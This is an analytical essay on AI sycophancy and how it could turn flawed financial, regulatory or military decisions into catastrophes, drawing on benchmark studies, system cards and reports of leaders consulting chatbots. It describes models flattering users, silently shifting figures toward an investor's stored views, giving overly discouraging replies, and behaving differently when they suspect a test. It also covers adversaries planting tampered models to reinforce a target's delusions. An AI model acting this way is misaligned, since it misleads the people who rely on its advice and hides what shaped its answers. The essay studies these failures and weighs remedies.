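This is one executive's opinion, and he used "psychosis" loosely to mean that his peers overestimate what AI can do, which they could do even with a model that never flattered them. But the distance he describes could make sycophancy harder to notice. A chief executive who gets a flattering assessment of a takeover hands the plan to other people, and may hear about problems months later from managers who have reasons to play them down.

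Even a badly failed takeover is rarely a catastrophe. Shareholders can lose their investment and staff may lose their jobs, but competitors can usually serve the company's customers. The exceptions are companies that can do far more damage than they are worth. If a chemical manufacturer with $1 billion in assets causes $10 billion of harm, it can pay for only a tenth, so the threat of bankruptcy doesn't restrain it enough. The AI developers in Wentworth's argument are an extreme case, since no company could compensate anyone for what he fears.

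### When an investor's preferences change the figures

*The Price of Agreement* (Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on two sets of questions about companies' official filings. The researchers all work for Writer, which sells AI software to businesses. For the FinanceBench questions, the model received the material in its prompt, while for the Finance Agent questions it had to find the evidence using software tools.

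The researchers pressured the models in three ways. In the first, a user rejected the model's answer, whether or not it was right, and told the model to try again. In the second, the user also proposed a wrong answer. In the third, the prompt included an invented profile of the user, with beliefs, preferences and past behaviour that pointed away from the correct answer. The table shows the share of FinanceBench questions that five of the models got right.

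| Model | No pressure | User rejects the answer | User proposes a wrong one | Profile of the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 87% | 91% | 87% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89% | 83% | 69% | 55% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83% | 71% | 71% | 24% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 79% | 72% | 66% | 32% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 79% | 74% | 76% | 27% |

Open disagreement had a modest effect on most models' accuracy. GPT-5.2 even improved slightly when the user rejected its answers, perhaps because it got a second try at the wrong ones. The profiles lowered accuracy much more. All eight models scored between 80% and 85% with unrelated text of the same kind, so the longer prompt can't explain the drop. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have lost more accuracy from open disagreement than from the profile, but the paper gives two figures for its accuracy with the profile, 62% and 45%.

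The models often gave no sign that the profile had influenced them. Zhao and colleagues used another model to judge whether each answer acknowledged the influence. After reading a profile, GPT-5.2 got 51% of the questions wrong, and 76% of those wrong answers did not acknowledge the profile. This means about 39% of all its answers were wrong with no warning to the reader. That share fell to 19% when GPT-5.2 retrieved the same information from a stored memory. It then got only 21% of the questions wrong, although 90% of those errors came without a warning.

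Some user preferences are a good reason for a model to change its answer. An investor may prefer to count a company's leases as debt, and a model can follow her definition. It should still tell her that it has done so, because another reader could mistake the result for the standard figure. A bank's chief executive who has used the same assistant for a year might circulate a summary without realising that the assistant had changed the numbers because of her stored opinions.

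Most investors would see much smaller falls in accuracy, because the researchers wrote every profile to conflict with the right answer. If a real investor's views conflicted with the right answer on one question in ten, with the same effect, GPT-5.2's accuracy would fall from 87% to about 83%. But the extra errors would be on questions the investor was already wrong about, which the average would not show. Using a separate model to remove the preferences from the prompt helped, but the eight models still got only 58% to 71% of the FinanceBench questions right.

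These questions have correct answers, whereas the value of a company or the risk of a loan is partly a matter of judgement. *CheatBench* (2026), a set of tests of whether AI systems game their tasks, includes a task closer to estimating risk. It asks models for the probability of seven future events, such as a crewed landing on Mars by 2040 or a fusion plant supplying the electricity grid by 2050. Each question has one version with no opinion attached, one from a user in the field who believes the event will happen, and one from a user in the field who doubts it. An eighth item concerns an investment in AI. *CheatBench* collects 100 replies to each of 28 prompts and counts any movement toward the user's side as sycophancy.

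This design doesn't require anyone to know what will happen by 2050. But a specialist's opinion is evidence, so a sensible forecaster might slightly raise her estimate for the believer and lower it for the sceptic. *CheatBench* would count both changes as faults. The investment item has a different weakness. In earlier trials, the user had the opposite interest, as a short seller who would profit from a fall in prices, and every model's estimate still went down. So some of the change came from something other than agreement, possibly a general caution about any user with money at stake.

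A more direct test would give a model one company's accounts and ask it to value the company separately for an enthusiastic buyer, a hostile short seller, and someone with no position. Neither *CheatBench* nor the study by Zhao and colleagues did this, and neither involved an investor who traded on the answer.

### How a bad investment could become a catastrophe

If an investor makes a bad purchase without borrowing, the loss falls only on her and anyone whose money she manages. If she has borrowed, the loss can exceed what she has, and her lenders must absorb the rest. The table uses invented figures and assumes that each party's assets fall in value by 5%.

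| Who makes the mistake | Assets | Own money | Loss | Loss left for lenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund with no debt | $1bn | $1bn | $0.05bn | None |
| Fund that has borrowed $29bn | $30bn | $1bn | $1.5bn | $0.5bn |
| All banks, with 8% of their own money at risk | $10,000bn | $800bn | $500bn | None |
| All banks, with 4% of their own money at risk | $10,000bn | $400bn | $500bn | $100bn |

A loss of half a billion dollars would not in itself be a catastrophe for a large economy, but it could start one if the lenders were themselves heavily indebted, or if the fund had to sell so much at once that prices fell and other funds had to sell too. A large enough fund could set off such forced selling even if it had no debt.

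The last two rows show how one official's mistake can affect every bank. Suppose a bank regulator is convinced that house prices won't fall much. She asks a model to review her proposal to halve how much of their own money banks must put at risk, and it calls the plan prudent. She invests no money herself, but the change lets every bank take on more debt. If they do, a 5% loss that they could have survived under the old rule leaves them $100 billion short.

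Sycophancy should be less dangerous in markets than an error all models share. If half of the funds expect prices to rise and half expect them to fall, a sycophantic model makes both sides bolder, and their purchases and sales roughly cancel out. A model that is optimistic with everyone pushes them all to buy. This protection disappears when most investors already hold the same opinion, as they do in a bubble, because a sycophantic model then makes the majority bolder. It also doesn't apply to a regulator, since nobody sets an opposite rule to balance hers.

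A fund's lenders also have money at stake and good reason to question its plans. But if a loan officer wants to keep the fund as a client and asks a model to confirm that the fund is a safe borrower, the lender's check may fail for the same reason as the fund's own.

### What politicians have said about their use of chatbots

The evidence about government is anecdotal. It shows that some leaders consult chatbots and, in a few cases, what they asked, but not whether a model's agreement changed what any of them did.

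The most useful public example comes from South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung. When he invited the heads of two investigative agencies to a Cabinet meeting, critics objected that this could undermine the agencies' independence. Lee replied on X that he had checked with Google's Gemini, and shared an answer that supported him. The Korea Times' *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling* (2026) reports that Na Kyung-won, an opposition politician, accused him of framing the question to get that answer. According to Na, Gemini had generated a warning that using the president's supervisory authority to justify the agency chiefs' attendance could threaten their political neutrality. The president's office said he had used Gemini to verify legal facts, not to make government decisions.

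Na's accusation describes sycophancy quite precisely, but the exchange doesn't prove that it occurred. The Korea Times also cites a Carnegie Endowment analysis by Danaé Metaxa and Alex Engler, which notes that chatbots can give different answers to identical questions. Distinguishing the effect of wording from chance would require asking Gemini the question many times in Lee's words, in Na's, and in neutral ones.

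Lee seems to have made up his mind before he asked, so Gemini probably had little effect on his decision. He used the answer to persuade other people, much as a minister might take a model's endorsement to cabinet. It doesn't seem to have persuaded them, and publishing it gave his opponents something to dispute. Lee had already said before taking office that he relied on ChatGPT more than on his aides for data research and analysis, according to The Business Times' *AI won’t replace the president. It might govern our decisions*.

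US President Donald Trump has been less open. When a reporter asked him in September 2026 what he used AI for, he answered, "I don't wanna tell you that" (quoted in The New Republic's *Trump Refuses to Say What Exactly He’s Using AI For*). On 1 October, TIME magazine cited an official who said he was present when Trump spent hours in December 2025 questioning Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, during a private meeting with Musk in the Oval Office (reported in Bot Mutiny's *Trump Quizzed Grok on Maduro Capture Reaction, TIME Reports*, 2026). Many of the questions were about his presidency and legacy, and one was about how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro.

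Grok reportedly described Maduro as a repressive and deeply unpopular dictator whose fall many Venezuelans would celebrate. US forces captured him on 3 January 2026, and people celebrated in the streets. Officials told TIME that Trump came away thinking Grok was ingenious.

The question in the headline of Euronews' *Did Trump order Maduro's kidnapping based on Grok's advice?* (2026) can't be answered from the public evidence. The account of the meeting comes from one unnamed official, and TIME printed no response from the White House, Musk or xAI. Antena 3's *Înainte de capturarea lui Nicolas Maduro*, a Romanian report based on news agencies, notes that nothing TIME published shows Grok recommending the capture. Trump was already ordering missile strikes on Venezuelan boats when the meeting took place.

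Grok's answer may not have been sycophantic either, since it turned out to be largely right. But its success shouldn't have impressed Trump much. Suppose he thought it equally likely that Grok was candid or that it told him whatever he hoped to hear. A candid model might have predicted celebrations 90% of the time, and a flattering one always would have. After the prediction came true, the chance that Grok was candid should have been

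0.9 / (0.9 + 1.0) = 0.47

which is slightly lower than before. An easy question with a welcome answer can't show whether a model will give an unwelcome one. The answer also dealt with only one part of the decision. Crowds can celebrate a dictator's fall whether or not the next government can run the country.

Lee could reverse a decision about who attends Cabinet meetings a week after making it. A head of government who orders an attack on another country can't undo it in the same way, and may need very few people's agreement to give the order. A flattering AI answer is more likely to contribute to a disaster in government through a decision of that kind than through the legal and administrative questions that politicians have mostly admitted to asking.

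Other leaders describe more limited use. French President Emmanuel Macron told the broadcaster France 2 that he regularly uses AI for many purposes but doesn't leave decisions to it, according to a Russian-language report on Mail.ru. US Senator Tommy Tuberville has said he uses ChatGPT on long drives to learn about subjects such as Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people. A model has less opportunity to flatter him when he asks for basic facts than when he asks it to assess his own bill, because a factual question reveals little about which answer he wants.

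In Britain, Tech.eu's *AI minister shuns ChatGPT for ministerial business* (2026) reports the government's reply to a freedom of information request. Neither the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, nor the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had used a chatbot for ministerial business since their appointments in September 2025. Kendall's predecessor, Peter Kyle, had asked ChatGPT for policy advice and suggestions of podcasts to appear on.

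A minister who doesn't use chatbots may still read text written by one. The British government said that Kendall and Narayan "do not personally use chatbots" in their ministerial business but that AI tools support the work they direct. In the US Congress, staff of Representative Anna Paulina Luna accidentally left text from Claude in a summary of an amendment to a defence bill. If an official who knows what a minister wants asks a model to draft her briefing, the model can still adapt it to her view, and she will read it as the official's own judgement.

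### When the user and the model strengthen each other's beliefs

Each of those reports concerns a single answer or a general habit. RAND, an American research organisation that often advises the government, has studied what could happen over much longer exchanges. Its report *Manipulating Minds* (Treyger, Matveyenko and Ayer, 2025) examines the delusions known as "AI-induced psychosis". The leading explanation it gives is that the model's sycophancy and the user's own cognitive vulnerabilities reinforce each other.

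*Technological folie à deux*, named after the French term for a delusion that two people share, describes how the loop works. A user tells the chatbot something she believes, and it agrees in the confident tone of an informed outsider. She becomes more certain and states the belief more strongly. The chatbot bases its next reply on the conversation so far, including her new message, so it supports an even stronger version of the belief.

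A small calculation shows why the same loop could be harmless for most people and serious for a few. Suppose a user starts 10 points more convinced of something than the evidence justifies. The model reflects 80% of her excess conviction back to her, and she adopts half of what it reflects. Her first exchange adds 10 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 4 points, the next adds 1.6, and the total approaches

10 / (1 − 0.8 × 0.5) = 16.7

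If she adopted everything the model reflected, the total would approach 50. If the model also exaggerated her view enough that the two numbers multiplied to 1 or more, her conviction would grow without limit under these simple assumptions. Someone who contradicts her between conversations reduces the effect, and aides who repeat her opinion increase it.

RAND's explanation depends on a vulnerable user, but in simulations by Chandra and colleagues, even users who reasoned perfectly could become certain of a false claim. Kiplinger's *A Scary Emerging AI Threat* says RAND found 49 documented cases and that about half of those people had previous mental health conditions, while RAND's own summary says most had prior conditions or delusions. The summary describes the case evidence as sparse and uneven, and it doesn't claim to have confirmed the loop.

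Treyger, Matveyenko and Ayer judge that accidental cases of AI-induced psychosis will probably remain limited in scale and won't be concentrated among people in a position to affect national security. HSToday's *AI-Induced Psychosis Raises New Questions for National Security* reports this as a finding that such cases are unlikely to affect people in critical roles, which is a stronger claim, because a rare and evenly spread problem can still affect some of them. OpenAI estimates that about 0.07% of its active users show signs of a possible mental health emergency in a given week. If 3,000 senior officials used its chatbot and resembled other users, about two of them would show such signs in a given week. The estimate covers emergencies with any cause, so most may have nothing to do with the chatbot, and officials with access to secrets may have colleagues who would notice sooner.

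RAND worries more about deliberate attacks on people whose judgement matters. HSToday's *AI-Induced Psychosis* describes how an adversary might isolate an intelligence officer from friends, fill his social media with conspiracy theories and encourage him to rely increasingly on a chatbot. Kiplinger adds that the adversary might install a tampered model on the target's device. RAND also considers a future AI system with harmful aims of its own. RAND sees obstacles to these attacks, including that AI companies would probably detect a campaign quickly, that many people aren't susceptible, and that beliefs are hard to turn into actions.

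These deliberate attacks would exploit sycophancy, but the harm wouldn't be goal-free, because the adversary or the AI system would have chosen the target and the belief. For harm that nobody intends, RAND's conclusion is fairly reassuring about psychosis but largely leaves out ordinary misjudgment. A minister who overestimates by 20 percentage points the chance that a neighbouring country will back down hasn't lost touch with reality, so she wouldn't appear in a collection of cases like RAND's.

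## Whether training and better procedures can remove the problem

Better-trained models or better working habits might protect a minister who is overconfident but not deluded. If each new generation of models flatters less than the last, leaders may face the problem for only a few years. But if developers reduce flattery only in the situations they test, it could last longest in the situations that matter most to leaders.

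*Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) tested an early fix on Google's PaLM models. On questions with no correct answer, larger models and models tuned to follow instructions agreed with their users more. Some models also endorsed sums that they could identify as wrong. Extra training on artificial examples reduced both behaviors, which is encouraging for advice about plans, where there is rarely an agreed answer. But the training worked best when the researchers first removed examples containing claims that the model couldn't evaluate on its own, and that filter might leave very few examples about border plans.

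### What developers report about recent models

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) describes how the company tests for sycophancy and many other faults. An investigator model probes Opus 5 in about 3,200 simulated sessions based on about 1,600 mostly handwritten scenarios. A judge model then scores Opus 5's behaviour on several dozen dimensions.

When a user insisted on something that Opus 5 could identify as wrong, it gave in more often than the older Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Mythos Preview, but less often than all the other recent models. Sycophancy still seems to be declining overall. *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a table on the test-results site Wizwand, lists sycophancy prevalence scores of 14.5 for GPT-4o and 5.2 and 4 for two versions of GPT-5. Those models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores show the direction of change but not the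 current level.

Some models may have started to err the other way. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 was much less sycophantic than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but gave slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Testers found Opus 5 slightly condescending. Both effects were small, but decision-makers may stop consulting an AI assistant they find tiresome.

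A model may also be franker when it suspects a test. Sonnet 5 voiced such suspicions much more often than earlier models, while Opus 5 voiced them less often, for reasons Anthropic doesn't know. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions more generally that finding no failures in the company's alignment tests doesn't establish that a model is reliable across settings.

Real conversations avoid part of this difficulty. Anthropic ran an automatic classifier over conversations in which people had asked Claude for personal guidance. The criteria were whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. In a passage Willison quoted in May 2026, the company reports sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

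Even 9% could matter to someone who asks repeatedly. If a minister had ten separate conversations about her plan, and each had an independent 9% chance of being sycophantic, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.91^10 = 0.61

At the rate for relationships, it would be 94%. A border dispute is like a quarrel between partners in that the model hears only one side's account of what the other wants. The higher rate might be a better guide for that reason, but that is a guess, because the figures don't cover government work.

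### What independent tests add

Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, tested three recent commercial models, GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, and the open model Llama 4 Scout. They used quarrels from the Reddit forum that Cheng and colleagues had drawn on. Each model judged a post in the user's own words and then judged a neutral, third-person account of the same events. If p is the share of cases in which the model blamed the user less when the user told the story, and q the share in which it blamed the user more, the measure of deference is

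score = 0.5 + (p − q) / 2

A model that ignores who is speaking scores 0.5. The commercial models scored between 0.47 and 0.50, so they were no gentler with the user on balance, and one was slightly harsher. Llama scored 0.56, so p exceeded q by 12 percentage points.

These results favour the sceptics of catastrophe and fit what Anthropic reports. But the score is a net figure, so a model that softened its verdict in 30% of cases and hardened it in another 30% would also score 0.5, even though the first group of users received flattering answers. Isley and colleagues caution that they tested only one signal, the user's position in a moral conflict, and don't conclude that the models are independent in general.

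They also question some earlier evidence. When they had a model rewrite human comments to engage more thoughtfully with the user's point of view, the verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases, but the comments scored higher on standard measures of social sycophancy, including three from the ELEPHANT benchmark. Some of the validation that ELEPHANT counted against models may therefore have been tact. This objection doesn't affect ELEPHANT's finding that models often cleared both parties to a quarrel, because that test compared verdicts. A tactful reply to the border minister can also still leave out what happens if the neighbour stands firm.

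Other tests of models from the past year are less reassuring. As described earlier, GPT-5.2 coped far better with open disagreement than with a profile of the user's preferences, and GPT-5.4 far better with a self-described expert than with a "verified source". Developers seem to have made the most progress in getting models to resist open pressure from users, which is the easiest kind to test.

Deference to sources may need a separate fix. Kumar and Chopra removed the internal component associated with authority from five open models. Four of the models then agreed less with a wrong source, and the researchers detected no loss of accuracy on 300 general knowledge and reasoning questions or 200 mathematics problems. But neither set tests whether the models also stopped trusting good sources, which a ministry's assistant must be able to trust when it reads intelligence files.

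None of these sycophancy results concerns a military or political plan. Researchers have mainly tested facts, personal advice and moral quarrels. The forecasting and investment questions in *CheatBench* come closest. The design of *SyPS* (2026) would transfer easily to such plans. It gives a model the same situation with different introductions, including a neutral one, one in which the user is completely sure of being right, and one that begins "I really need you to tell me my view on this is reasonable". A researcher could replace its everyday questions and quarrels with a military deployment, a bank rescue or a trade ban.

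### Why a franker model may lose users

Cheng and colleagues found that people tend to prefer models that approve of them, so a developer that makes its model more candid may lose customers to competitors that don't.

Developers can also increase sycophancy while aiming for something else. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations to sound warmer while keeping their meaning and facts the same. They then trained GPT-4o and four open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters on the rewritten conversations. They tested the warm and original versions of each model on questions about trivia, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

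The warm models had higher error rates on every set, by amounts ranging from 4.9 percentage points on trivia to 8.6 on medicine. The average increase was 7.4 points, though the paper's abstract gives a higher range of 10 to 30 points. The researchers then added a sentence to each question to see which additions widened the gap.

| What the user's message added | Extra errors in the warm models |
|---|---|
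| Nothing | 7.4 points |
| An emotion | 8.9 |
| Sadness in particular | 11.9 |
| A wrong belief | 11.0 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |

Most of the damage occurred even when the user stated no opinion. Stating a wrong belief widened the gap by roughly 4 points, and this increase is the part due to sycophancy. The researchers also tried messages in which the user expressed closeness to the model or spoke as its superior or subordinate. Across all of these, the gap was 6.6 points, slightly smaller than without such messages, so there is no general sign that the user's relationship to the model widened it.

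Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest one lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They gave shorter answers, but adjusting for length left a gap of 7.0 points. In the most useful test, the team trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The error rates of these versions ranged from 13 points below the originals' to 3 points above, depending on the model and question, so training on new replies didn't in itself cause the warm models' extra errors.

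In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, a warm tone had no detectable effect on how sure people were that they were right. Both results can be true, because warmth may have little direct effect on readers while training a model to be warm makes it less likely to contradict them. A ministry would therefore have a reason to prefer a model trained for a plain style. Telling a finished model to be curt might not have the same effect, since instructions to be warm, without any training, produced smaller and less consistent losses in accuracy.

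Commercial developers may use more sophisticated training than the experiment did and avoid some of the loss in accuracy. The models in the experiment are also old, and all the main questions had known answers. The results show that warmth can reduce accuracy, but not that it necessarily does.

### Turning an assertion into a question

The user can remove some of the pressure herself. For *Ask Don't Tell*, a UK AI Security Institute study, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 debatable yes-or-no questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine. They turned each into ten other versions, including a plain statement and statements beginning "I believe that…" or "I am convinced that…". Some versions denied the claim, and others attributed it to "the user". GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered each of the 440 prompts ten times. GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 then scored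 every reply from 0 to 15 for flattery, excessive agreement and similar faults.

Replies to questions scored close to zero for sycophancy, while replies to the other versions scored higher. The difference grew with the user's certainty. By the study's estimates, if half of the replies to plain statements exceeded some level of sycophancy, about 72% of replies to "I am convinced" and similar wordings would exceed it. Expressions of belief had nearly as large an effect, so softening "I'm convinced" to "I believe" would do little to reduce sycophancy.

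The team then tried several remedies on prompts that weren't questions. The second column below converts their estimates into the same terms. The starting point is a level that half of the untreated replies would exceed.

| Remedy | Replies above that level |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Tell the model not to be sycophantic | 35% |
| Have the model rewrite the prompt as a question, then answer it | 27% |
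| Have a separate model rewrite it first | 16% |

A separate model probably does better because the answering model never receives the original assertion. Changing "I believe" to "the user believes" helped only slightly, and less than telling the model not to be sycophantic.

Part of the advantage of questions comes from how replies are scored. A neutral question contains no opinion for the model to agree with, so the reply can hardly show excessive agreement. A stricter test would check whether the model's judgement changed, for instance whether it supports a claim when the user asserts it and rejects the same claim when the user denies it. The typical reply also scored only 1 out of 15, so there was often little sycophancy to remove. The study covers single replies on personal topics, and GPT-4o, by far the most sycophantic of the three models, is the oldest.

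For the border plan, the rewriting might look like this.

| Version | Prompt |
|---|---|
| Biased | I'm convinced the neighbour will back down if we move two brigades up to the border. Please assess my plan. |
| Same claim as a question | Will the neighbour back down if two brigades move up to the border? |
| Neutral | A state is considering moving two brigades up to a disputed border. How might the neighbouring state respond, how likely is each response, and what would each mean for the move? |

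The middle version removes the minister's conviction but still mentions only the result she hopes for. The last version also removes her ownership of the plan and asks directly about what her first draft left out. She should withhold only her conclusion and still give the model the relevant facts from the intelligence file, since a neutral prompt with no evidence would get a poorly informed answer.

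Phrasing a prompt as a question doesn't necessarily make it neutral. "The neighbour will back down, right?" strongly suggests which answer the user wants. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) examines how endings like "right?" affect sycophancy in 106 language models. Dubois and colleagues warn that an automatic rewriter can also change what a user meant. If the minister has already decided to send the brigades and wants help supplying them, turning her request into a question about whether to send them would get in her way, though raising that question would occasionally be useful.

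### Keeping the verdict while softening the tone

Some leaders will reject a correct objection because it sounds rude. Isley and colleagues looked for a way to make models more receptive, meaning that they acknowledge and engage with the other person's view while remaining free to disagree. They first described receptiveness to Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash and told them to write that way. The models became more receptive but also deferred more. On 200 posts, Claude's deference score rose from 0.47 to 0.56 and Gemini's from 0.49 to 0.54.

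They then had each model write its answer first and reword it in a separate step without changing the judgement. This increased receptiveness by 1.4 standard deviations for Claude and 2.1 for Gemini, measured against the spread among human comments. Deference barely changed, at 0.48 and 0.50. The order matters because the judgement is fixed before the model adjusts the wording for the user's feelings. A government could adopt the same procedure fairly cheaply by storing the first answer, so that an official can check whether the polite version still contains every objection.

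An experiment with 200 people suggests that readers would welcome more receptive criticism. Each participant read about five quarrels and compared an original reply with a more receptive version. Both replies told the person asking that they were in the wrong. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the receptive versions of human comments 1.5 points higher, and they thought the person asking would be more likely to listen to them. For replies written by models, which were already fairly receptive, the gain was only 0.13 points.

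However, the readers were judging a reply to somebody else, and people tend to prefer approval when their own conduct is being judged. A minister may admire how tactfully a model corrects her rival and still dislike being corrected herself. Tact could make her more likely to read the objection to the end, but nobody has shown that it would change her decision.

### Training officers and appointing a sceptic

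Kwik proposes combining technical fine-tuning with training that would prepare military users for whatever sycophancy the fine-tuning fails to remove. He gives no measurements of how well either works in military work.

A lecture on sycophancy would probably be the weakest form of user training. An officer who learns only to be suspicious may ignore the model when it is right, as some distrustful clinicians did. Training might help more if it taught habits that don't depend on spotting flattery. An officer could ask for likely enemy responses before stating a preference, or present his own plan as someone else's. The trial in which doctors did better by using a model from the start modestly supports the first habit.

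The Small Wars Journal article on commanders who rely on chatbots proposes appointing a model as a sceptic to challenge the plan. A model has no career to protect, and it can produce a dozen objections in seconds, including one the staff may have missed.

A model that always objects is no more informative about whether to proceed than one that always agrees, because both verdicts depend on the user's position. If the minister proposed keeping the brigades at home, the model that always objects would object to that too, and might persuade her to send them.

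A less extreme sceptic would object often but not always. Suppose 20 of the 200 major decisions in a year involve a badly flawed plan. The table compares three invented advisers.

| Adviser | Flawed plans it endorses | Sound plans it opposes | Chance that a plan it opposes is badly flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | 12 of 20 | 9 of 180 | 47% |
| Candid | 4 of 20 | 9 of 180 | 64% |
| Trained to object | 4 of 20 | 90 of 180 | 15% |

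If leaders always followed the advice, replacing the sycophant with the habitual objector would stop eight more flawed plans but also 81 more sound ones. That would be worthwhile only if a flawed plan did more than about ten times the harm of losing a sound one. This could be true of decisions that might start a war, but stopping a sound deployment can also lead to war if the deployment would have deterred an attack.

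Leaders wouldn't always follow the advice. The habitual objector opposes 106 plans a year, and 90 of them are sound, so a busy minister would soon stop reading its reports. That would be a mistake, because a plan it opposes has a 15% chance of a serious flaw rather than the usual 10%, but few people would act on such a small difference. Leaders can ignore human warnings too, as they did before the wars in Iraq and Iran.

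A model acting as sceptic could be more useful if it had to name a specific weakness instead of giving a verdict. The minister's staff can check an objection such as "The plan has no step for the case in which the neighbour mobilises" in a few minutes, whereas "This plan is risky" applies to almost any deployment. The specific objection is worth reading even if the model objects to everything. An official could also set a condition in advance, for example that a cabinet paper must answer the model's most serious objection in writing. The answers might be empty, but the cabinet could see them.

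### When the leader doesn't want an objection

All of these remedies assume a user who would accept a good objection. A leader who dislikes dissent can rephrase the question until she gets support, or ask another model. Suppose every available model is candid by the standard of the table and endorses only 20% of badly flawed plans. If she tries four models whose answers are independent, the chance that at least one endorses a flawed plan is

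1 − 0.8^4 = 0.59

This is almost exactly the 60% chance of an endorsement from a single sycophantic model. In practice, models share much of their training data, so their answers would be less independent and the chance would be lower. But she could raise it again by changing the wording between attempts, for instance by adding "I've already decided" or leaving out an awkward report.

A minister could ask her ministry to buy a more agreeable product. The purchasing department could resist this by requiring each candidate model to give the same assessment of a plan whether the plan is attributed to the minister or to a rival. But the department works for the minister, so she may well get a model that fails this test if she prefers it.

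Better training would do less for this leader, who could probably have found support among her aides anyway. It would do more for a minister who is undecided, asks once, and would change the plan if she learned from the reply what it depends on.

Procedures can still limit what the determined leader does with a favourable answer. If the ministry's system keeps every version of her question with its answer and sends them all to cabinet, her colleagues will see that she got the same objection from three models before getting a favourable answer from a fourth, though she could avoid this by using her own phone.
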